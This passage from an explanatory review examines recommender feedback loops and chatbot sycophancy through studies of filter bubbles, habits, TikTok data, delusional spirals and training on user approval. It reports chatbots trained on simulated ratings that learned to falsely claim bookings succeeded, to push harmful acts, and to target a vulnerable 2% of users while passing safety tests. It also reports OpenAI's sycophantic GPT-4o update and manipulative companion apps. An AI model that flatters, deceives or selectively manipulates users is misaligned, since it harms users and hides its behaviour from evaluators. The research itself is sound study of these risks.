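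Porcaro and colleagues cautiously suggest that particular levels of diversity caused the change. All the participants received electronic music, so the study can't show how much their attitudes would have changed without it. Repeated listening might have been enough to change them, as the mere-exposure rule predicts, and people who volunteer for a music study may be unusually curious.

*Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) is often cited in debates about filter bubbles. It followed users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. The films the site recommended to each user became slightly more alike over time. But users who took the recommendations experienced less narrowing than those who didn't, and gave films higher ratings.

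The study measured what people were shown and what they watched. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so someone who enjoys surprises might both follow them and watch a wide range of films. People may also narrow their viewing as they get older, or after they have seen the famous films that people tend to watch first. The result counts against the simplest filter-bubble story, but it doesn't show that recommendations broaden anyone's taste.

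### Habit and self-control

Economists call a product habit-forming if using it now increases demand for it later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this in *Digital Addiction* with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid a random group to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day compared with the control group. In the three weeks after the payments ended, its use was still 19 minutes a day lower, about a third of the original reduction. In the following three weeks it was 12 minutes a day lower, about a fifth.

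A habit need not be a problem, since people also form habits of playing the guitar. To measure self-control, Allcott and colleagues let another random group set daily time limits for their future selves. This reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who expected to use their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set a limit that could bind them. Using a model fitted to the results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the reductions in minutes come directly from the experiment. (A later section discusses the conflict between the self who scrolls and the self who sets the limit.)

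The experiment shows that habits form, but not how much recommenders contribute to them, because the payments and limits did not change the ranking. The recommender may account for some of the lasting reduction in use. A person who spends an hour less on an app each day gives it less information, so its recommendations may become less appealing. To separate this effect from habit, an experimenter would have to keep feed quality the same in both groups.

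### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) attribute a lasting change in use mainly to the recommender's learning. They analysed an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For eight days, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

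Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group. The table gives the difference in use between the two groups, including people who never saw a reminder.

| | During the campaign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
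| Total use | +2.18% | about +1% for six weeks, then no detectable difference |

The researchers also estimate that people who saw a reminder because of the boost increased their night-time use by 93%. The 93% figure exaggerates the rise because they divide it by the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. People who saw a reminder at 2 a.m. probably already used the app at night much more than average.

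To explain why a reminder to sleep had the opposite effect, Luo and colleagues propose that the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that suits a user best, and m₀ the system's estimate of it, which is also the share it shows. The match between feed and user is

1 − (θ − m₀)²

New responses move the estimate to

m = m₀ + ω·(θ − m₀)

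where ω, between 0 and 1, measures how informative they are. Updating the ranking is costly, so the system does it only if m differs from m₀ by more than some threshold Δ.

Suppose that the user's taste θ is 0.5, the system's initial estimate m₀ is 0.1, and the smallest change that triggers an update, Δ, is 0.1. Ordinary use produces few responses to celebrity videos, so ω might be only 0.1. The estimate would then rise only to 0.14, too small a change to trigger an update. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.3 and the system changes the feed. The match improves from 0.84 to 0.96 and stays there after the campaign. This is another form of hysteresis, in which the change in the system's estimate persists. The user's taste stays the same throughout, so in this account the campaign affected habits of use without causing drift.

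Changes in the feed partly support this explanation. Subjects that often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign gained a larger share of recommendations, and the changes continued after the boost ended. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, stayed the same. But the share of games rose more than the share of celebrity videos. It rose by 3.9% of its earlier level both during and after the campaign, while the celebrity share rose by 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% after it. During the campaign, the treatment group's feeds contained on average only about 0.4 more celebrity videos a day. Even if the whole increase occurred among the people the boost reached, each would have received two or three extra a day, in a feed of roughly 400 videos.

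Luo and colleagues also predicted that the feed would change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

A habit of staying up late could also explain part of the result. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would lead people to repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the feed's mix of subjects changed. But people may watch different things at 2 a.m., and the ranking takes the time of day into account, so the habit could change the mix by itself. Users also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category. The system may have been choosing better videos, or users may have become easier to please. The researchers acknowledge that they can't completely rule out a stronger attachment to the platform.

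### Nine million TikTok views

Records of ordinary use cover longer periods than most experiments. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth et al., 2023) draws on 9.2 million video views from 347 people who donated their TikTok histories. Daily time on the app increased the longer people had been using it, while their attention to the videos remained at about 45%. This fits a growing habit, but the study had no comparison group, and people who lost interest and left TikTok were probably less likely to donate.

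In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, a second team (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to measure how closely TikTok follows a user's known interests. They analysed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 donors who had seen at least that many. These 220,000 views were about 2% of the total. They labelled a video as "exploiting" known interests if it met any of seven conditions, such as coming from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos or sharing a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked.

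Slightly more than half of the videos met at least one condition. After the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still met one by chance. They conclude that TikTok exploits known interests in 30–50% of recommendations. The share stayed roughly constant after the first 100 videos, so the feeds did not become steadily more personalised by this measure.

The labels describe exposure and don't measure changes in taste. If a user gradually moved from cooking to football, each new video could still resemble the previous 50, and the share labelled as exploiting known interests would stay the same. Vombatkere and colleagues report that liking videos and following creators have the largest effects on personalisation. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. But likes and follows are among the conditions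 for labelling a video as exploiting known interests, so part of this difference follows from the definition.

TikTok may also have changed since then. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that many results were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date. Personalisation rose steadily for test accounts that watched videos to the end. For accounts that liked videos, the feed covered a wide range of subjects at first, then became much more personalised after about 1,000 videos. The test used TikTok's website, which may handle likes differently from the app.

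### Individual and collective variety

Recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making the population's choices less varied. Suppose three people buy the same amount, but one buys only tea, another only batteries and the third only dog food. Each product makes up a third of all purchases. If a recommender persuades each person to buy as much coffee as their usual product, each now buys two products instead of one, but coffee makes up half of all purchases.

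Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, examined this pattern in a simulation. They started with real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then generated two years of further choices under eight recommenders. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently.

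The study measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when a single item gets almost all of it. At the end of the Amazon simulation, higher adoption had made individual consumption slightly more even under most recommenders, but had made collective consumption less even. Under one recommender, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, individual consumption became much more even and collective consumption changed little.

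Over time, however, each user's consumption became less even at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows consumption. But their adoption rates include zero, where users ignore the recommender. If consumption narrows even then, recommendations can't be the whole cause. When the simulated users choose independently, 40% of the items they consider are the ones they have consumed most often, which encourages repetition. The coefficient also counts only items the person has consumed, so someone who plays just two artists equally often gets a perfect score for evenness.

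The simulation can't show that recommendations change tastes, because its users have almost no individual tastes. When they choose independently, an item's expected appeal depends on its popularity and on how varied the user's past choices were, not on whether the user prefers jazz or metal.

### How to detect a changed taste

To detect a change in taste, an experiment needs to randomise exposure, wait long enough for temporary effects to fade (a washout period), and then observe a choice made outside the feed.

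Suppose a platform randomly chooses half of a large group of users to receive extra baking videos for three months. It then shows everyone the same random mix of videos for two months, after which researchers offer each user a free magazine. The table shows how the users who received extra baking videos would differ from the others under each of four explanations.

| Effect of the extra videos | While they continue | First day of the same feed | After two months | Choice of magazine |
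|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | watches more baking | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Passing interest | watches more baking | watches more baking | no difference | no difference |
| Habit of watching baking in the app | watches more baking | watches more baking | may watch more baking | no difference |
| Lasting taste | watches more baking | watches more baking | watches more baking | picks baking more often |

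Randomly splitting users into two halves controls for ageing, because both halves age at the same rate. Showing everyone the same mix of recommendations removes the effect of better matching, because the system no longer uses what it has learned about each person. The researchers also have to track who leaves the platform, because departures can look like a change in taste.

The magazine test helps to separate taste from a habit tied to the app, but it can miss a real change in taste, because someone may learn to love watching people bake without wanting to read about it. A choice between baking and gardening programmes on another service would be a closer test.

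Some existing experiments have one or two of these features.

| Experiment | Randomised change | Choice outside the feed | Washout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | displayed ratings | partly, through ratings and, in related work, willingness to pay | no, ratings came immediately after viewing |
| Allcott and colleagues | payments and time limits, not the feed | no | yes for the payments, with six weeks of follow-up |
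| Luo and colleagues | ranking of one kind of video | no | partly, because the altered feed remained |
| Yu and colleagues (news on YouTube) | hidden news videos | no | partly, because the altered recommendations remained |

None of the studies has all three. Facebook's experiment with borderline videos also ended without testing both groups on the same feed. The TikTok and MovieLens studies weren't randomised. Porcaro and colleagues measured attitudes towards a genre, which are closer to taste than viewing time is, but they had no comparison group that received other music.

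A platform could run a better test by extending the sleep-reminder experiment. When the boost ended, the platform could reset the system's estimates for a random half of the treated users to their values before the campaign. If only the users whose estimates were not reset kept staying up late, the lasting effect would come from what the system had learned. If both halves did, the users themselves would have changed, and a choice outside the app could help show whether they had acquired a new taste or only a habit.

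## Do chatbots trained on user approval form the same loop?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a large language model that has learned from huge amounts of text. Developers then train the model further on judgements of its replies, some from paid raters and some from ordinary users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A company can use these ratings much as a video platform uses clicks, and the coupled equations from the first section still apply. The reply takes the place of the item a(t), the rating is the response y(t), and the user's beliefs and preferences make up the state x(t).

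A recommender chooses among existing items, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one reader. If nobody has made a video defending a user's theory of physics, a recommender can't show one, but a chatbot can write a defence in seconds. A chatbot also receives more information, because its users may explain what they believe, fear and plan to do, while a recommender has to infer their reasons from clicks. Each reply also depends on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own replies, and some chatbots remember the user between conversations.

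Chatbots trained on user approval can form feedback loops at three speeds. Within a conversation, the user expresses a view, the chatbot agrees, and the user restates it more firmly, without any change to the model. Over weeks or months, ratings or return visits enter the training data, and the model changes for everyone. Over years, people write text and form opinions under the influence of one model, and later models learn from both.

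Chatbots can also change users in different ways. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every evening about her plan to leave her job and open a bakery. She may come to think the bakery is more likely to succeed, which is a change in belief. She may stop asking her sister and ask only the chatbot, which is a change in reliance. Or she may come to care more about independence and less about a steady income, which is a change in preference, and the only one of the three that counts as drift. All three could produce longer conversations and more approval, so the company might not be able to distinguish them using its records. Most research on chatbots concerns belief.

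### How agreement can build a false belief

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots in *Technological folie à deux* (2025). In 300 simulations, they found that the user and the chatbot each made the other more paranoid.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model this loop formally in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A user is unsure about a false claim, for instance that vaccines are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts and reports one. She then revises her confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

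Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, so a fact that supports the false claim multiplies the odds she gives that claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a fact that opposes it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she passes 99% confidence in the false claim once the supporting facts outnumber the opposing ones by 12.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. With no sycophantic replies, users almost never became 99% confident of the falsehood. With 10% sycophantic replies, they did so significantly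 more often, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of them did.

At 100%, the replies contain no information about the world, and the outcome depends on chance early in the conversation. If the user's first message happens to favour the false claim, the chatbot confirms it, her confidence rises to 60%, and she is more likely to repeat it. She ends up convinced of the false claim about 74% of the time. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, misled fewer users at every level, so the harm doesn't come from false statements alone.

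Restricting the chatbot to true facts helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Only 40% of the facts support the false claim, but when the user states that claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts available to the chatbot supports it. If the chatbot always picks a supporting fact when it has one, then once she is more than about 71% confident in the falsehood, the next reply is more likely to strengthen her belief than to weaken it. Below that level, the replies tend to move her back towards the truth.

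Chandra and colleagues also tested users who had been warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and who estimated how often it was. Far fewer of these users became certain of the falsehood, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, the number was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, users could easily detect the flattery. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled warned users more often than one that invented facts, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

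The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" fits the small effects better than the large ones, which occur among users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. If a user's model of the chatbot is correct and she starts at even odds, she reaches 99% confidence in a falsehood only if she sees evidence at least 99 times as likely under the falsehood as under the truth. By a standard theorem of probability, this happens in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when a chatbot has a billion users. The user in their model also has nobody else to ask, whereas a real user might end the spiral by calling a doctor.

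### A threshold for flattery

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add the user's liking for flattery. They write H for the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the false belief, so that H = 0 means even odds. For a user with no initial leaning, the equation is

dH/dt = a·H − 2r·sinh(H)

The first term represents sycophantic feedback. The second represents the user's tendency to return to even odds, at a rate set by r. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small but grows much faster than H when H is large. The gain a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how strongly the user responds to flattery.

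When a is below 2r, the only fixed point is even odds, and it is stable. When a is above 2r, that point becomes unstable and a stable one appears on each side. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, the stable points are H = 2.18 and H = −2.18, or about 90% confidence for or against the false belief. A slight initial leaning determines which one the user reaches. The same kind of switch occurs in the recommender model of Lankireddy and colleagues when the system relies heavily enough on its estimate of the user.

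Reliable outside evidence acts as a constant push against the false belief. With the numbers above, a push of less than about 0.90 lowers the user's confidence only while it lasts. A stronger push removes the false fixed point, so the user comes to reject the false belief and can keep rejecting it after the push ends (hysteresis). A chatbot that selects true sources to fit the user's belief has the opposite effect, because its citations increase the gain. This agrees with Chandra and colleagues' result on selected facts.

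Ghosh and colleagues assume that informed users hardly respond to flattery, which removes the loop. In Chandra and colleagues' model, informed users know about sycophancy but still have to work out how far to discount the replies. Chandra and colleagues report that in user studies, some people grew sceptical when they noticed sycophancy, while others accepted or even welcomed it. They also describe Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a mathematical discovery, and Eugene Torres, who believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Neither team fitted its equations to real conversations.

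### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and journalists referred some of the others. Where the model was known, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features, such as expressing romantic interest, and checked a sample of the labels by hand.

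More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half had long discussions about whether the chatbot was conscious.

Moore and colleagues examined which messages preceded long conversations by predicting how many messages would follow each one, allowing for its position in the conversation. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was over 50% longer.

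Romantic messages may keep people talking, but someone who wants to talk for a long time may also be more likely to declare their love. A company that trained a chatbot to prolong conversations would probably reward romantic messages whether or not they made the conversations longer, just as Pinterest's ranker can credit an image with saves that it didn't cause.

All 19 people had reported harm, so the study can't show how common these spirals are, or whether romantic messages are associated with long conversations among ordinary users. Two of the 19 account for almost half of the messages. Some labels are also unreliable. The language model agreed with the human raters only slightly more often than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

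### Who influences whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), from the same project, uses nearly the same logs to estimate how much users and chatbots influenced each other. The researchers labelled every message as endorsing a delusion or not. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this effect shrinks by a fixed proportion with each turn.

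The table gives the estimates. Strength and average influence are in log-odds, so a value of 0.69 doubles the odds of a delusional message and 1.09 roughly triples them.

| Influence | Strength of one message | Half-life in turns | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
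| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect almost disappears within a few turns. The chatbot's own messages affect its later ones less at first, but this effect lasts over five times as long, so the effects of successive messages build up. Recommenders have no close counterpart to this, because a recommender's past choices affect its next one mainly through the user's responses. The finding also suggests that making a chatbot agree less with the user wouldn't be enough, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to stay consistent with what it wrote. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover from a bad reply as well as whether they avoid giving one.

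A version of the model without influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs much worse. This shows that delusional replies help to predict the user's later messages, but not that they cause those messages. If a user's mood shifts the conversation towards a grandiose theory for an hour, both sides will produce a run of delusional messages. The labelling may also strengthen the pattern, because the language model that labelled each message was given the three before it, so a delusional reply could affect the label on the user's answer. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment designed to produce delusions would be unethical.

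### Experiments on advice and dependence

Researchers can ethically vary a chatbot's sycophancy when less is at stake, and Chandra and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that did so. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that sycophantic chatbots mislead novices in problem-solving tasks, which is an effect on judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that sycophantic AI makes people more dependent on it and less willing to act for the benefit of others.

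Dependence is a form of reliance, and it can feed the slower loop because people who return more often give more ratings. A weaker intention to help others is closer to a change in preference. But it could also result from a change in belief, for instance if the chatbot persuades someone that a friend has treated them badly and doesn't deserve their help. To tell whether the preference or the belief changed, researchers would have to correct the belief and see whether the intention recovers.

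People may also use a chatbot because they want it to influence them. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell more among those who used a therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Over weeks or months, approval can change the chatbot as well as the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to get good ratings from other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. After each batch of conversations, they adjusted the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then collected a new batch.

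They used four settings, in which the simulated users sometimes approved of harmful behaviour.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | wants support for something harmful, such as drug use, and approves of getting it | to encourage it |
| Booking | asks for a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
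| Advice | is undecided about a harmful act, and gives higher ratings after trying it and enjoying it | to leave out the dangers and steer the user towards the act |
| Politics | asks a question that reveals an opinion | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued, but only some of it involves changing the user. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot learns to match wishes and opinions the user already has, as in the learning loop of the first section. In the booking setting, the chatbot creates a false belief. The advice setting is the closest to the two-round example with football videos, because the chatbot gets a better rating later by changing what the user does first. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

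Real users also wouldn't all reward harmful advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users approved of good advice, and a minority still approved of harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It used the users' background descriptions to tell the groups apart, even when these contained no mention of gullibility.

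Training on user approval favours a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement only to the users who approve of it. Suppose that 98% of users approve only of good advice, 2% approve only of harmful encouragement, and a reply earns 1 point if the user approves and 0 otherwise. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98 points, one that gives everyone harmful encouragement averages 0.02, and one that gives each group what it approves of averages 1. Targeting the 2% adds only 0.02 points to the score for good advice, so a company watching only average approval could easily miss the harm.

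### Safeguards that partly work

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety-training examples into the data. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they made the chatbot look safer by improving its scores on standard tests.

Using a second language model to judge conversations and remove the harmful ones before training often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This was harder for the second model to recognise as harmful.

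Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative chatbots from the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice, the difference in scores disappeared. If a chatbot misbehaves only with certain people, a general test may miss this because it includes no one like them.

The experiment shows that a common kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a weakness in users' ratings. It doesn't show how many real users have that weakness, because the researchers wrote it into the simulation. They cite work by Wen and colleagues on a milder version of the same problem with real people, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about whether answers were correct.

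Williams and colleagues found the same result in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but these too are small and old by 2026 standards. The evidence on newer models concerns their behaviour after release. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 50–70% of responses across several leading models, and Moore and colleagues found both sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations in their logs. Neither finding shows whether training on approval would still lead a current model to single out 2% of its users.

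### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which users' ratings helped make a released chatbot more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

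OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it added that the update introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that the changes weakened the main reward signal's influence. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. But the new version did well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI therefore used users' approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the finished model was good.

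The episode shows half of the slower loop in a real product, since user approval changed the model. It doesn't show the other half, in which the model changes users' preferences and therefore their later ratings, and a few days would hardly be long enough to detect that.

OpenAI responded that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should penalise flattery that people come to regret. But a system optimised over a longer period can also gain more by changing its users, as the long-horizon recommenders did, and someone who has come to depend on praise may stay satisfied for a long time.

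### Retention and what developers say about it

A company can also train a chatbot on whether people come back. The chatbot company Chai Research optimised its chatbots for retention (Irvine and colleagues, 2023), and Williams and colleagues cite this work as an example of repeatedly releasing a chatbot and retraining it on users' responses. Users give a thumbs-up to a single reply, but they may return because of good answers, loneliness or habit, so a chatbot trained on retention can be rewarded for all three.

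Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often claim not to optimise for time spent, citing OpenAI's 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The loop can exist even if such a claim is true. If people approve of replies that make them want to continue, training on approval will lengthen conversations without anyone making length the goal. The same can happen if a company trains several versions for helpfulness and releases the one with the best retention, an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied.

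Some products seem to discourage users more directly from leaving. A 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, found that companion apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to end a conversation. Outsiders would need to know the rewards and their weights to judge how closely ChatGPT's training follows OpenAI's stated aim, as they would for X's ranking formula.

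### When models learn from people who learned from models

The slowest loop passes through successive models and can affect people who never talk to each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or disappear.

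In one mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same number. Everyone keeps taking measurements, each with an independent random error. People report their current estimates to the AI, which combines them and announces the result to everyone. Each person then treats the announcement as fresh evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier report.

Let p(t) list the weight of the evidence that each participant has gathered directly, and q(t) the total weight that each one gives to their current estimate. Then

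q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W·q(t)

where the matrix W records how much each participant trusts the others. If there are n people, the AI gives each person's report a trust of λ₁, and each person gives the AI a trust of λ₂, the outcome depends on the product n·λ₁·λ₂. Below 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. Above 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a false value. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough, where 1 would mean trusting a report as much as one's own evidence. (The printed theorem refers to each person's private estimate, which always converges to the truth, so the result must concern the combined estimate.)

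This happens because the same evidence is counted more than once. With a product of 1.1, each trip from the people to the AI and back raises the apparent weight of old evidence by 10%. A measurement from the first round eventually counts about 117 times as much as one made 50 trips later, so new evidence can no longer correct an early mistake.

But "false" in the theorem only means not exactly right. With 100 people, a product of 1.1 and equal trust in both directions, the group typically settles on a value that misses the truth by about 2% of the usual error in a single measurement. The group becomes far too confident in an estimate that is nearly correct. A large error would require something this version of the model leaves out, such as a mistake that most people share from the start. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people may trust each report less when there are more reports,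 which would keep the product low.

Qiu and colleagues' simulations produce much larger shifts. One hundred agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-nano, held opinions on four contentious questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, they consulted an authority that appeared to be an expert but took its views from the agents. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, no new evidence entered the discussion, and the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority. Some shifts, such as a move towards hedged statements, also varied with the language model used, so the result may depend partly on how language models imitate people.

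### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree, with broad subjects near the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. Their main measure of diversity is high when two random concepts from users' messages tend to be far apart in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics and religion.

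The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. The hypothesis as stated predicts a fall in both groups.

The researchers then used a regression kink design to test whether the trend changed direction when the site switched to a new version of a model. The method assumes that other influences on diversity change smoothly, so a sudden change in slope on the day of the switch suggests that the new version caused it. The trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data, although for one of them the result depended on the measure. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, the results for all six measures of diversity suggested a fall after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

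Qiu and colleagues regard this as early evidence and acknowledge that they don't know why diversity fell. Even if the new versions caused the fall, a version differs from its predecessor in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. If it is better at programming, for instance, it may attract different requests. Qiu and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a browser extension alters chatbots' replies for a random group of users. This could test how the replies affect users, but not whether later models learn from the users who were changed.

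The measure also records what people write about rather than what they believe, so someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may have the same faith as before.

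## What should a system optimise when preferences can change?

When a system affects what users want, "give users what they want" is no longer a clear instruction. A user's earlier and later preferences can rank the same actions differently, so someone has to decide which ranking the system should follow.

Suppose a system serves a user either A or B in each of ten rounds. The user initially values A at 1 and B at 0. After being served B once, the user permanently values B at 3 and still values A at 1. The table gives the total value of two policies under the user's original preferences and under the changed ones.

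| Policy | The user present in each round | The initial user | The final user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | 27 | 0 | 30 |

Serving A doesn't change the user's preferences, so the three totals are the same. With B, the first serving is worth 0 to the user who receives it, and the other nine are worth 3 each. The initial user would rate all ten servings 0, while the final user would rate all ten 3, including the first.

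### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in a general form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system moves through a series of states and maximises the total of a fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version, the DR-MDP, has five parts:

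- S, the possible states of the world outside the user's head.
- Θ, the user's possible cognitive states. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects the user's judgement, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T, the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a user in cognitive state θ would give to action a when it leads from state s to state s′.

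T would include the psychological update rules from the third section. The subscript on R is new, and it lets a user in one cognitive state judge a round they experienced in another.

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it maximises total R_θ over all rounds. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the system can bring about. The ten-round example is ambiguous because the best policy for the initial user is to choose A in every round, while the best policy for the changed user is to choose B in every round.

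To get an answer, the designer has to add an objective, U(ξ), that scores the whole history ξ of states, actions and cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. The table applies each to the example, assuming the user would get A in every round without the system.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the user present in each round | B | rewards changing the user |
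| Final reward | the user at the end | B | rewards it even more |
| Initial reward | the user at the start | A | holds people to old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | the user as they would have been in each round without the system | A | gives no credit for improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | the user present in each round, but the system may not alter the natural course of preferences | A | forbids nearly all influence |
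| Myopic reward | the present user, for the next round only | A | permits influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | one version of the user that the designer selects | A or B | needs a reason for the selection |
| ParetoUD | every version the system could bring about, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | A | gives each version a veto |

(UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". "Pareto" means that no other permitted policy is better for one version of the user and at least as good for the rest.)

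### Objectives that reward influence

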